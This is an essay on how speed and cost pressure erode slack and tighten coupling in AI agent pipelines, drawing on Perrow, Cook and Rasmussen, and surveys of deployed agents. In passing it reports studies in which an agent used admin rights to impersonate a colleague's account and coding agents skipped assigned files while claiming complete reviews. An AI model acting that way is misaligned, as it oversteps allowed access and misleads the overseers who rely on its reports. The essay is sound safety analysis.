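# Speed and cost pressure and the loss of slack in deployed AI agent pipelines

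## Slack and coupling in an agent pipeline

An agent pipeline is a series of steps in which AI models choose and carry out actions through software tools, with each step using the results of earlier ones. Companies use these pipelines to answer customers, write software and set up accounts for new employees. Slack is time, capacity, money or authority beyond what normal operation needs. It lets a person or a program notice a fault and correct it before it spreads. An hour's hold on outgoing payments is slack, and so is a reviewer with an empty queue. Slack costs money every day but saves money only when something goes wrong, so a company that wants to work faster or more cheaply always has a reason to cut it.

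The theory that links lost slack to accidents predates AI agents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow later wrote in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* that three of the four failures that day had happened before, and that the operators would have easily handled any of the four on its own. Together, the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made the situation worse by doing what they had been trained to do.

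### Complexity and coupling

*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999 edition) sorts systems along two dimensions. The first, interactive complexity, is how much parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. An assembly line has little of it, because a jam in the middle does not combine with a jam at the end. A chemical plant has more. Engineers use waste heat from one part of the process to warm another, so a fault in the first can show up in the second.

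In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with little time or room to intervene. Perrow writes in the same book that the term comes from mechanics, where it means "no slack or buffer or give between two items". A dam is simple but tightly coupled, since nobody can isolate a failed component from the rest. A university is loosely coupled despite its complexity, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and delay or retract a mistaken decision.

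Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity produces failures that nobody can interpret at first, and tight coupling removes the time to interpret them. He called the result a "normal accident" because it follows from the way the system works, not because it happens often.

According to *Normal Accidents*, a process in a tightly coupled system cannot wait until someone attends to it. Its steps come in a fixed order, only one route leads to the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The system also has few buffers beyond those designed into it. A buffer is slack placed between two steps, such as a delay, a queue or a staging area. People can often improvise buffers in a loosely coupled system but seldom in a tightly coupled one, although the operators at Three Mile Island did use two pumps that were not designed to cool a core,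 and one of them ran for days.

An office that handles refunds on paper has buffers that no one planned. A form sits in a tray overnight, and a colleague glances at it on the way past. When one program calls another, the next step starts within milliseconds unless a programmer has written a pause. In air traffic control, the buffer is deliberate. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) note in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that controllers keep aircraft well apart so that they can correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. This spacing is slack, and it limits how many planes can land in an hour.

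In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) judged AI models to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems at the time fed one model's output into another. They expected that to change. As a simple way to keep coupling low, they suggested a screen that asks the user to confirm an operation before it goes ahead.

### A refund in five steps

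An agent pipeline feeds each agent's output to the next agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as systems that combine a language model with other software, such as memory and tools, to carry out tasks on their own. A tool here is any function the model can call, for instance to search a database or send a payment.

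Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. The shop's complaints agent reads the message, looks up the order, issues a refund through the payment service, updates the accounts and emails the customer. As described, this pipeline has most of Perrow's marks of tight coupling, since the steps run in a fixed order without pauses and there is only one route to a refund. If the customer mentions two orders, the agent might look up the wrong one, worth $400. It would then refund $400, record $400 in the accounts and confirm $400 in the email. Every later step would repeat the mistake, so comparing the steps with one another would not reveal it.

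Agents can also fail in ways their designers would not have anticipated. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

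The shop can build five kinds of slack into its pipeline. The simplest is waiting time, where the payment service holds each refund for an hour before releasing it. That helps only if someone looks at the held refunds within the hour, which requires spare reviewer capacity, meaning staff with time to read an odd case. The closer reviewers are to full capacity, the longer a case waits or the less attention it gets. A pipeline's accuracy is a poor guide to how much reviewer capacity it needs. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

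A second check is a review step, where a person or program must approve an action before it takes effect. In the shop, a separate program could compare the refund with the complaint and the order before any money moves.

The shop can also set aside a budget for retries, so that a lookup that times out does not end the run. But retries are risky when an action affects the outside world. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again pays the customer twice. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. Programmers normally guard against this with an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. In another benchmark, putting a key on every write lowered the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. But an agent writes its request anew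 each time, and a key derived from the first version may not match one derived from the second. Retries can also hide how unreliable an agent is. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks. The share of tasks that a model completed at least once ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3% across the models. The share it completed all five times, which is the kind of reliability a pipeline that issues refunds needs, ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%.

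Lastly, someone needs the authority to stop the run. Perrow saw a dilemma in who should have that authority. Tightly coupled processes move fast and require decisions from the centre, where people can see the whole system, but unexpected interactions require decisions from the operators nearest the fault. In the shop, a support clerk may be the first to notice customers thanking the shop for payments that are far too large. The clerk can limit the damage only if the shop lets clerks halt payments without asking a manager.

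### What a check is worth

If each of the five steps is right 99% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. Out of 10,000 complaints, about 490 end with at least one error. A check that catches 80% of these faulty runs misses about 98, which cuts the rate of undetected failures from about 4.9% to 1%. The table adds variations, including a nominal check, which is a review step that formally exists but seldom stops a harmful action.

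| Check on the refund pipeline | Faulty runs caught | Undetected failures per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 490 |
| Nominal check | 5% | 466 |
| One working check | 80% | 98 |
| Two working checks that miss different faults at random | 96% | 20 |
| Two checks that miss exactly the same faults | 80% | 98 |

These figures assume that the check covers every run before the money moves, that someone fixes whatever it flags, and that it never stops a good refund. The last assumption is optimistic. If the check wrongly flagged 5% of the good runs, reviewers would get more false alarms (about 475) than real faults (392).

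The calculations also assume that one error spoils a run and that no later step repairs it. Wang and colleagues use a small model of a long run to illustrate how much repair matters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run carrying an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no repair, about 10% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If a run carrying an error also has a 25% chance per step of returning to a clean state, about 60% are still going. The parameters are invented, but the two cases differ only in the chance of finding and undoing an error.

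The main problem with the arithmetic is that it assumes independent errors, and the evidence is against that. Under that assumption, a chain of steps that are each 99% reliable would fail more often than not from 69 steps onwards. Wan and colleagues tested the assumption by giving models tasks singly and then in chains of up to 20. With independent errors, the single-task results would imply a 41.4% success rate on the 20-task chains, but the models completed 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not re-examine every intermediate task in a chain. The rest probably arises because a model that can handle the early tasks in a given setting can usually handle the later ones too. A survey of the field, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and describes the alternative as runs that go either well or catastrophically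 wrong.

An agent's errors can make its later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its own earlier work and found that its later accuracy fell. They also read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, followed a similar pattern.

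In a pipeline of only five steps, dependence between the steps changes the failure rate less than the severity of the failures. If each step errs in 1% of runs, then 10,000 runs contain 500 errors. Those errors could spoil as many as 500 runs, with one error in each, or as few as 100, with every step wrong. The failure rate must therefore lie between 1% and 5%, and the 4.9% rate for independent steps is close to the worst case.

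Dependence between the pipeline and its check does more harm, because it undermines the 80%. A language model checking another model's work may well make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share errors, and that the overlap is larger between models that are individually accurate or come from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which means the ten supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. (The usual formula for correlated samples gives the same figure, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.) Comparing two models' verdicts doesn't reveal the mistakes they share, because when both accept a claim nothing gets flagged, whether they are both right or both wrong (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across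 Models*, 2026).

Checks also catch some kinds of fault more often than others. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged a faulty tool's explicit error message in 91% of trials, but flagged a plausible wrong value in only 59%. A $400 refund for a $40 kettle is the second kind of fault.

### Slack, waste and nominal checks

Spare time and capacity count as slack only if they would help somebody correct a fault. If no person or program checks the shop's queue of held refunds, the hour's hold is waste, and removing it does not make the pipeline less safe. A reviewer who sits idle on a quiet Tuesday may still be slack, if they would have time to investigate a burst of strange refunds on Wednesday. The practical test is to name a fault that the spare resource would expose and a person or program that would then act on it.

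Extra safety equipment can cause an accident. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. They fault Perrow for treating redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. The shop could cap automatic refunds at the price of the order without adding a delay or a reviewer.

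A nominal check is harder to recognise than an idle queue because it produces approvals and keeps people busy. Like a working check, it adds latency (the time between a request and its result), and in the table it stops 24 faulty runs in 10,000. Both programs and people can make a check nominal. In a study cited by Wang and colleagues, coding agents skipped files they were told to review in 68% of runs, and in four fifths of those runs they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. In another study, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic tests instead of looking for evidence of a fault.

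Agents can notice a fault and still fail to correct it. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, yet no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often such warnings work, but it suggests that a review step needs the power to halt or reverse a bad action as well as spot it.

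### Average results and worst results

A shop can remove a working buffer and see no change in its average results. Suppose it issues 100 refunds an hour around the clock, averaging $40, and holds each for an hour before paying it. Once a year someone misplaces a decimal point in the price database, and every refund comes out ten times too large. Staff notice after half an hour and can cancel the 50 affected refunds at no loss, but without the hold the shop would already have overpaid by $18,000.

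Those 50 refunds are 0.006% of the 876,000 that the shop pays in a year, and the loss comes to about two cents per refund, too small to show up in a monthly average. The averages that managers watch would improve, since customers would get their money an hour sooner. But the blast radius, meaning how much of a system one faulty change can damage, has grown. The hold also has limits, since it would save only the last 100 of 1,000 bad refunds if staff took ten hours to notice.

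Other defences also hide the loss. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argues that safeguards and practitioners block most failures before they do harm, and that a catastrophe requires several small failures to combine. The shop's missing hold does no damage until a pricing error occurs. A period without incidents after the removal is therefore weak evidence that the hold was unnecessary. If pricing errors occur at random, once a year on average, the shop has about a 61% chance of getting through the first six months without one, whether or not it kept the hold.

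## The claim that economic pressure tightens coupling

Perrow's best-known thesis is that a major accident becomes almost inevitable in a system that is already complex and tightly coupled, whatever people do to increase safety, according to PSNet's summary of *Normal Accidents* (2019). The economic claim is that production pressure, meaning pressure to deliver more, faster or more cheaply, tightens coupling by removing slack. Either claim could be true without the other. Engineers with an unlimited budget might build a tightly coupled plant because the chemistry requires it, and a bakery could cut every buffer to save money and still be too simple for a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

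### What Perrow wrote about ships and power grids

In Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, production pressure acts mainly on people who run a system that is already dangerous. Piccard's (2011) book review of the 1984 edition describes this pressure as the desire to keep a plant running as much as possible and to restart it quickly after a disruption. Perrow's example is the chemical plant at Flixborough, England, where a 1974 disaster killed 28 people. Operators under this pressure may be unable to follow every safety rule and still produce enough to keep their jobs.

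Perrow makes a similar point about shipping. According to Hetherington and colleagues (2006), he attributes the industry's tendency to cause errors to economic pressure, the social organisation of crews, the structure of the industry, insurance and the difficulty of regulating ships internationally. In this summary, economic pressure contributes to error rather than to tighter coupling. Later research does describe a loss of slack at sea. *Production and protection*, a study based on interviews with seafarers, cites findings that fewer people complete more tasks in less time, with shorter passages and rapid turnarounds in port.

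But a shipping accident can spread without pressure from deadlines or budgets, as in Perrow's account of a tanker on the Mississippi. The tanker scraped a wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then along a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

*Normal Accidents* also describes coupling that loosened over time. Perrow thought that many production processes had probably begun as complex and tightly coupled, and that experience and better designs and procedures had then reduced both the complexity and the coupling. His example is air traffic control. This passage is evidence against reading the book as a theory of ever-tighter coupling.

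Perrow (2007) develops the economic claim more fully in a chapter of *The Next Catastrophe* on the North American power grid. Until the 1990s, most local utilities were regulated monopolies. They kept spare generating capacity for surges and breakdowns, and used the lines between neighbouring utilities mainly as backup against a sudden loss of power. Advocates of deregulation considered the spare capacity wasteful. A 1992 law and later rules encouraged companies to trade electricity over long distances, so the emergency links began to carry heavy commercial traffic. After a Supreme Court decision in 2000 opened the lines to all traders, the number of times operators had to shift power away from a loaded line rose sixfold in two months.

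The chapter states the claim most directly by quoting Eric Lerner, a critic of deregulation at the American Institute of Physics, who wrote that the effect of the new rules was "to more tightly couple the system physically" while running it closer to capacity. Perrow agrees but calls this the minority view. He reports that most engineers who published on the subject expected profits to pay for better lines, though he adds that the published literature reflects the industry's outlook. Physics Today's *What's wrong with the electric grid* instead reports wide agreement among experts that the grid's physics and its new economic rules were bound to conflict. Johnson applied accident-investigation methods to the blackout of August 2003 and mapped arguments both for and against deregulation as a cause.

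Perrow's figures fit his claim but are weak evidence for it. He counts 41 major outages in the first half of the 1990s, affecting 355,000 customers on average, and 58 in the second half, affecting 410,000 on average. If outages struck independently and at a steady rate, chance alone would produce a gap that wide between the two counts about one time in ten. The averages are even weaker evidence, because a single huge blackout can move them. There is also a simpler explanation, which is that demand grew by 35% over the decade and capacity by only 18%. Perrow himself remarks that nobody needs "a fancy theory" to explain large failures under those conditions.

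Cost-cutting explains only part of the 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people. An engineer at the regional grid operator went to lunch without switching a monitoring tool back on. Alarm software then failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and so did its backup, without alerting anyone. Meanwhile, FirstEnergy had cut maintenance, including tree-trimming, and four of its lines failed, at least three of them because they touched trees. Seven minutes of cascading failures cut power to parts of eight states and Ontario. The maintenance cuts explain why the lines touched trees, but not the engineer's mistake or the software failures. The tight coupling that spread the failure was also partly a matter of physics, since operators cannot queue electricity while they investigate a problem.

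Perrow also stresses that the grid had been remarkably reliable for decades "despite the production pressures of mounting demand". He blames later behavior by wholesalers, who manipulated the market, and large producers, who neglected to invest. His claim is therefore conditional, in that pressure removes slack when regulation no longer protects it.

A later essay, Perrow's *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), comes closer to a general statement. Perrow writes that unexpected interactions "appeared to stem from" designs that emphasised efficiency and speed. He recommends a network of modules instead, in which a failure in one does not cascade through the rest. But he denies that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and Fukushima were normal accidents. He attributes them to management failures, which complexity and coupling aided but did not cause. An organisation that ignores warnings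 to save money can therefore have a catastrophe without any change in its coupling.

### How pressure could remove slack

Perrow gives cases but not much of a mechanism. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed one in 1997, and *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applied it to hospitals. In this model, an organisation's state is a point on a map with three borders. Past one border the organisation goes broke, past another its staff have more work than they can handle, and past the last it has accidents. Pressure to save money and effort pushes the point away from bankruptcy and overwork, and therefore towards accidents.

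Only an accident shows for certain where the accident border lies, so organisations set their own limit some distance short of it. When they cross that limit and return unharmed, they call the episode a near miss. Cook and Rasmussen argue that near misses can slowly shift the limit outwards, since each one makes the old limit seem too cautious. Sociologists call a similar process the normalisation of deviance. A painful, well-publicised accident usually moves the limit back in a single step. The model therefore predicts long periods of erosion interrupted by sudden corrections, which is consistent both with companies removing checks and with companies restoring them after an accident.

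So far this explains why safety margins shrink, but a small margin is not the same as tight coupling. A driver who follows the car ahead too closely has a small margin even if a crash would involve no other cars. In the model, coupling affects how far a disturbance moves the point. A small disturbance that would move it only a little in a loosely coupled organisation can carry it across the remaining margin in a tightly coupled one.

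Hospitals are usually loosely coupled because each unit has its own staff and some freedom to improvise. If intensive care is full, a new patient can stay in the recovery room or the emergency department for a while. That freedom disappears when every unit is full. Cook and Rasmussen describe a large American hospital where surgeons were finishing a routine operation on patient A:

- Patient A could not leave the operating room, because the recovery room was full.
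- One of the recovery beds held patient B, who should have gone straight to intensive care but had no bed there.
- The intensive care bed held patient C, who was well enough for an ordinary ward.
- The ward bed held patient D, who was ready to go home but was waiting for a relative to collect him.

A late lift home had stopped an operating room, and one spare bed anywhere in the chain would have kept the delay from spreading. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks, and senior managers became involved in individual decisions about beds, transfers and when to start surgery. In another case, staff anaesthetised a patient before the intensive care bed needed after the operation was free, as had become routine. The condition of the patient in that bed then worsened, and staff had to cancel the operation.

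Cook and Rasmussen call this condition "going solid", a term from nuclear power. A boiler is manageable while it holds both steam and water, but its behaviour changes suddenly when water fills it completely. At Three Mile Island, steam in a tank called the pressurizer acted as a buffer, absorbing shocks in the pipes. Piccard explains that the operators thought the tank was about to fill with water, so they cut back the emergency cooling water to protect this buffer, and the core overheated.

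The switch from loose to tight coupling can be abrupt. Suppose ten hospital units could each take an overflow patient, and each is full independently of the others. The table gives the chance that all ten are full at once, leaving a patient with nowhere to go.

| Share of the time each unit is full | Chance that all ten are full |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

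A manager who raises the first figure from 50% to 80% gets far more use out of the beds and still finds room somewhere on most days. After another such increase, the manager can no longer count on finding room. Real wards tend to fill up at the same time, such as during flu season, so they are more likely to all be full than the table suggests.

Staff respond by hiding slack. Cook and Rasmussen describe nurses who report that an empty bed is still "being cleaned", and practitioners who keep a recovered patient in intensive care to save the bed for a surgical patient of their own. This protects one unit but prolongs the shortage for everybody else. Official figures can also be wrong in either direction as a result, since a hospital that looks full may have reserves its managers cannot see.

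The paper offers cases and a model but no accident counts. According to the paper, going solid makes accidents more likely and harder to recover from but does not directly produce them. The paper leaves to other research the question of whether full hospitals harm more patients than hospitals with empty beds.

### Testing the argument

The claim can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. Slack costs money every day, while its benefit is rare.
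2. Budgets and rivals reward managers who cut it.
3. Nobody can see the safe limit until the organisation has crossed it.
4. Less slack means tighter coupling.

If all four hold, organisations under pressure will keep cutting slack until something goes wrong.

It is easy to accept that slack costs money. Cook and Rasmussen note that a full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients, so its finances may well improve. But the benefit of slack is not always rare. Spare beds are useful in every surge, and a hospital that gives them up will have patients waiting in corridors within days, which gives managers quick and embarrassing feedback. The premise that the benefit is rare fits much better for slack that guards against unusual faults, such as the refund shop's hold against a pricing error that happens once a year.

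Advocates of lean manufacturing, the approach associated with Toyota, dispute that buffers have any safety benefit, because they hold that buffers hide defects. Suppose a drill slips out of alignment on a line that makes 100 parts an hour, and 500 parts are waiting between the drill and the next station. The first bad part takes five hours to reach a worker who might notice it, and by then there are 500 bad parts. With only ten parts waiting, it reaches the worker in six minutes. Piccard, summarizing Perrow, makes the compatible point that tight coupling seems to be the most efficient arrangement for an assembly line, which has to respond promptly to a fault to avoid a long run of defective products.

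The objection also applies to the refund shop. Suppose the agent issues 100 refunds an hour, all too large, and the shop finds out only when customers write in, half an hour after the money arrives. Without a hold, 50 bad refunds have gone out by then. With an hour's hold, the first payment and the first message both arrive an hour later, so the shop has still sent 50 bad refunds when it finds out. The hold doesn't help because nobody checks the refunds during that hour.

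Still, the lean argument depends on a different kind of slack. Workers need the authority to stop the line and the time to find the cause, and the factory needs to be able to scrap or repair what it has already made. A factory that removed its stocks of parts and kept the line running through every fault would have neither a buffer against faults nor a chance to fix their causes. The objection is also weaker where the harm is immediate, because a sent payment is harder to recall than a badly drilled part.

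Organisations can feel economic pressure even without competitors. Dulac and colleagues quote an account of how NASA had to justify the Space Shuttle's budget by flying more missions, which left less time for maintenance and testing. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, managers gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down to the launch of a space station module.

However, firms bear much of the cost of their own failures, so they have a reason to keep slack that works. The share they bear varies widely by industry. Perrow argues that a massive blackout costs the public billions but interrupts a power company's income only briefly. Piccard reports that nuclear power companies knew they could pass most accident costs on to their customers. Petrochemical companies, by contrast, had strong economic incentives to operate safely and mostly ran their plants well, but oil refineries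 and ammonia plants still averaged more than one fire a year each. This rate doesn't show whether the incentives made the plants safer, because nobody knows how many fires the same plants would have had with weaker incentives.

Competition is also a poor proxy for economic pressure. The ten largest investor-owned American utilities increased their share of that group's generating capacity from 36% in 1992 to 54% by the end of 2000. Perrow expects this kind of consolidation to reduce slack even as it reduces competition, because he thinks large unregulated firms can neglect reliability without losing customers. His account is therefore at least as much about who bears the losses from a failure and who can force a company to prevent one as it is about competition.

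Near misses can reveal a system's safety limit before anyone gets hurt. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a confusing map and reports from air traffic control. *Normal Accidents* recounts that United Airlines had already warned its own pilots of the hazard, because United collected reports of near accidents and TWA did not. The next year the government set up a national reporting scheme under NASA, which gave immunity to those who reported except in extreme cases. It received over 4,000 reports a year. An earlier scheme under the aviation regulator had failed because pilots and controllers did not support it.

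So people can sometimes see the limit, but only if they have a reporting system they trust and companies share what they learn. The chemical industry had less of this. When Perrow attended a conference of West German and American experts on chemical plant safety, only one of the invited American company representatives came, and he was on holiday at the time.

Organisations can also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. Insulation had struck shuttles on several flights before the strike that destroyed Columbia, and Piccard points out that those flights showed only that the risk was probably below one in five. An organisation that crosses its own limit without an accident learns about as little as the refund shop does from a few months without a pricing error.

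The final premise is partly true by definition, since Perrow treats little slack as a mark of tight coupling. It is informative only if the slack was helping to catch or absorb errors. The refund shop could drop a nominal check with almost no loss of safety, but if it dropped its working check, it would miss about five times as many faulty runs. A critic who only counted checks would treat the two decisions as equal.

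Coupling can also tighten when nobody removes anything. Heavier use of the power lines between American utilities turned them from a reserve into a route along which problems could spread. Cook and Rasmussen warn that information technology tightens coupling in hospitals. They mention bar-code systems for controlling medication, some of which limit how staff can adapt when conditions change. They add that organisations sometimes accept tight coupling to prevent frequent small mishaps, even though it exposes them to larger accidents that are harder to foresee. The economic claim does not apply in those cases, because the motive is safety.

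Efficiency does not always require tight coupling, either. Dulac and colleagues argue that simpler, decoupled designs can usually meet the same basic goals as complex, tightly coupled ones, though they accept that designers choose the latter because they often do more, and more efficiently. If they are right, economic pressure encourages tight coupling but does not make it necessary.

### Organisations that keep their slack

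Some organisations do dangerous work for years with few accidents. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, who helped found research on high-reliability organisations, studied such groups in the 1980s and early 1990s. The cases included two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, the managers of a power grid, and firefighting teams. The researchers credited the organisations' success to four features: agreement that safety and performance both come first, a strong culture of reliability, constant learning from accidents and near misses, and extensive redundancy. If they are right, accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are not inevitable. Their work would also weaken the claim that economic pressure tightens coupling, because it would show that busy organisations kept their slack.

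Dulac and colleagues reply that the organisations in question were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors that barely interact, strictly limits how controllers hand an aircraft from one sector to the next, and keeps aircraft far apart. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes, or cancel flying in bad weather. It also has no goal that competes with safety, since the purpose of an exercise is to launch and land aircraft. In wartime the crew must also meet demands for speed. Dulac and colleagues suspect that safety then suffers, though they found no statistics comparing accident rates in peace and war.

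On this reading, the high-reliability cases provide little evidence about commercial firms. They show that slack can survive where safety is the main purpose of the work, and Cook and Rasmussen add that regulators usually watch such organisations closely. A private firm selling a product has neither protection by default.

The power grid does not fit this reply well. Perrow calls it tightly coupled and complex, yet he admired its record before deregulation, when it already served paying customers. It is the best evidence in the high-reliability research that an organisation can face rising demand and keep its reserves. Perrow would answer that regulated monopolies could afford those reserves. In *Electrical Blackouts*, written after the 2003 blackout, Apt, Lave and colleagues recommended air traffic control as a model for running the grid, which suggests that they thought air traffic control's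 safeguards could work in a commercial industry too.

### What would count against the claim

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins and others object that Perrow's theory gives no clear way to measure coupling. Researchers in the dispute over high reliability can therefore disagree about whether the same aircraft carrier is tightly coupled, and it is tempting to classify a system as tight or loose according to whether it has already had a cascading accident. Cook and Rasmussen concede that in 2005 hospitals had no metric for going solid.

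Indirect measures of coupling exist for some systems. If the parts of a power grid failed independently, the probability of a blackout would fall exponentially with its size, so very large blackouts would be extremely rare. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) reports research that found the probabilities follow a power law instead, which makes large blackouts much more common than they would be if failures were independent. This suggests that failures spread, but it can't show whether economic pressure made them spread.

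An agent pipeline is easier to measure than a hospital because software can record when each step begins and ends. An investigator can measure the time between an agent's decision and an irreversible effect, the share of planted faults that a review step stops, and the number of customers or machines that one bad action reaches before someone halts it. If these figures get worse after cost or speed targets tighten, that supports the claim. The order matters because a company may also shorten a delay after finding a better way to catch the fault.

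The claim would lose support if companies under strong pressure mostly removed nominal checks and kept the ones that stop harmful actions. It would also lose support if they removed working checks and faults spread no further than before, or if reviews and delays disappeared just as fast in organisations under no particular pressure. Air traffic control is already a counterexample to the unconditional version, because its coupling loosened as it developed. Defenders can reasonably reply that safety is the whole point of air traffic control, but they need to say in advance which organisations the claim covers. Otherwise they could call any company that keeps its slack a special case, and no observation could count against the claim.

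## What surveys of deployed agents show

Surveys of people who build and buy agents give the broadest view of how much slack production agents have. The most detailed is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), for which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 responses about systems in full use or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so each result is based on fewer than 86 answers.

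### How closely people supervise agents

Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of tasks in advance. One agent that handles insurance paperwork always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. At one of them, an agent diagnoses outages and proposes a plan, and engineers carry it out. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes don't affect the real one.

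Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed agents are evaluated by humans. They say the agents rely "mainly" on this method, which is too strong because respondents could choose several. Some 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules, often alongside people. Interviewed teams that used an AI judge sent its low-confidence cases to experts and had people check a random sample of the rest. Only 31 respondents answered the survey question about evaluation methods, so even if they were a random sample, the true share using human evaluation could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

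Neither finding is a count of review steps, although both suggest plenty of slack. The question about steps concerned "user intervention", which could include a customer who reads a chatbot's answer and types another question without approving anything. Human evaluation includes tests that developers run before release as well as checks on live work.

In the survey, research systems and prototypes run for more steps before a person intervenes than deployed agents do. If commercial use by itself removed slack, deployed agents should run for more steps. But a prototype has no customers to harm, and interviewed teams gave latency as one reason for capping the number of steps, along with the difficulty of the problem and the unpredictability of the agent's plans. A cap of ten model calls makes a run faster and cheaper whether or not anyone reviews the result.

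The sample probably overstates how careful companies are. Pan and colleagues looked for successful deployments and found participants largely through their own professional networks and events for agent builders. A company that withdrew its agent after a serious mistake would be unlikely to appear. The answers are also self-reported, and nobody checked them against the systems. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

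### Minutes for an agent, hours for a person

Most agent builders can tolerate slow responses, which suggests that companies are not removing checks to make agents respond faster. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of respondents could tolerate response times of minutes or longer, and 17% had set no limit. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams could run their agents asynchronously, meaning the user does not have to wait for the result. Some process requests in hourly or overnight batches. Of the 27 respondents who rated latency as a problem, four called it a critical obstacle, while 16 said their agent was slower than they would like but fast enough.

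This is because the alternative to these agents is a person doing the task. Interviewed teams said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than a colleague given the same task. A second check that adds 30 seconds makes almost no difference when a person would take a day. The main exceptions are agents that must respond in real time, such as voice agents.

Teams that can tolerate delay have room for slack, but they don't automatically get it. An overnight queue, like the refund shop's hold, helps only if it gets checked. Of the 15 teams that could wait, seven had people review the work at a relaxed pace, five ran the agent as a background process, and three did some of each.

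The motives that builders reported point to a different source of pressure. Asked why they had built an agent, 80% of 66 respondents cited productivity and 72% cited fewer hours of human work. Only 12% cited risk mitigation. A company that builds an agent to save labour can still work hard to make it safe, and 38% of respondents ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their greatest challenge. But the human hours that builders want to save include those of reviewers.

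Interviewed teams said that the cost of running their agents was negligible next to the pay of the experts involved, and they commonly measured productivity as total time to completion. By that measure, a human check only adds time. For example, if an agent takes five minutes to prepare an insurance request that would take a nurse 60, and the nurse checks the result in ten, doubling the agent's speed would save two and a half minutes. Dropping the check would save ten minutes and eliminate the nurse's remaining work. However, the insurance team learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

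The survey therefore counts against the simple version of the economic claim, that companies cut back on checks because their agents have to be fast. Companies may still be cutting back because reviewers are expensive, but a survey taken once cannot show whether they are.

### Longer runs since 2025

The interviewed teams used models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and later models can work alone for much longer. A ten-step limit that suited a model from mid-2025 may be unnecessarily low for a newer one. Managers were also cautious at the time. The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software in May and June 2025, and only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight.

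A Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and technologists found that by June 2026 workplace use of agents had risen sharply over the year, while most organisations still limited their autonomy (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). Some long pipelines still end with human review. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents that help DBS Bank prepare credit memos, with people responsible for the final analysis. A review at the end may be weaker than one every ten steps, since dozens of agents may build on an early mistake before an analyst sees the memo. Lorica also warns that most published results of this kind come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

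### Changes to live systems without a reviewer

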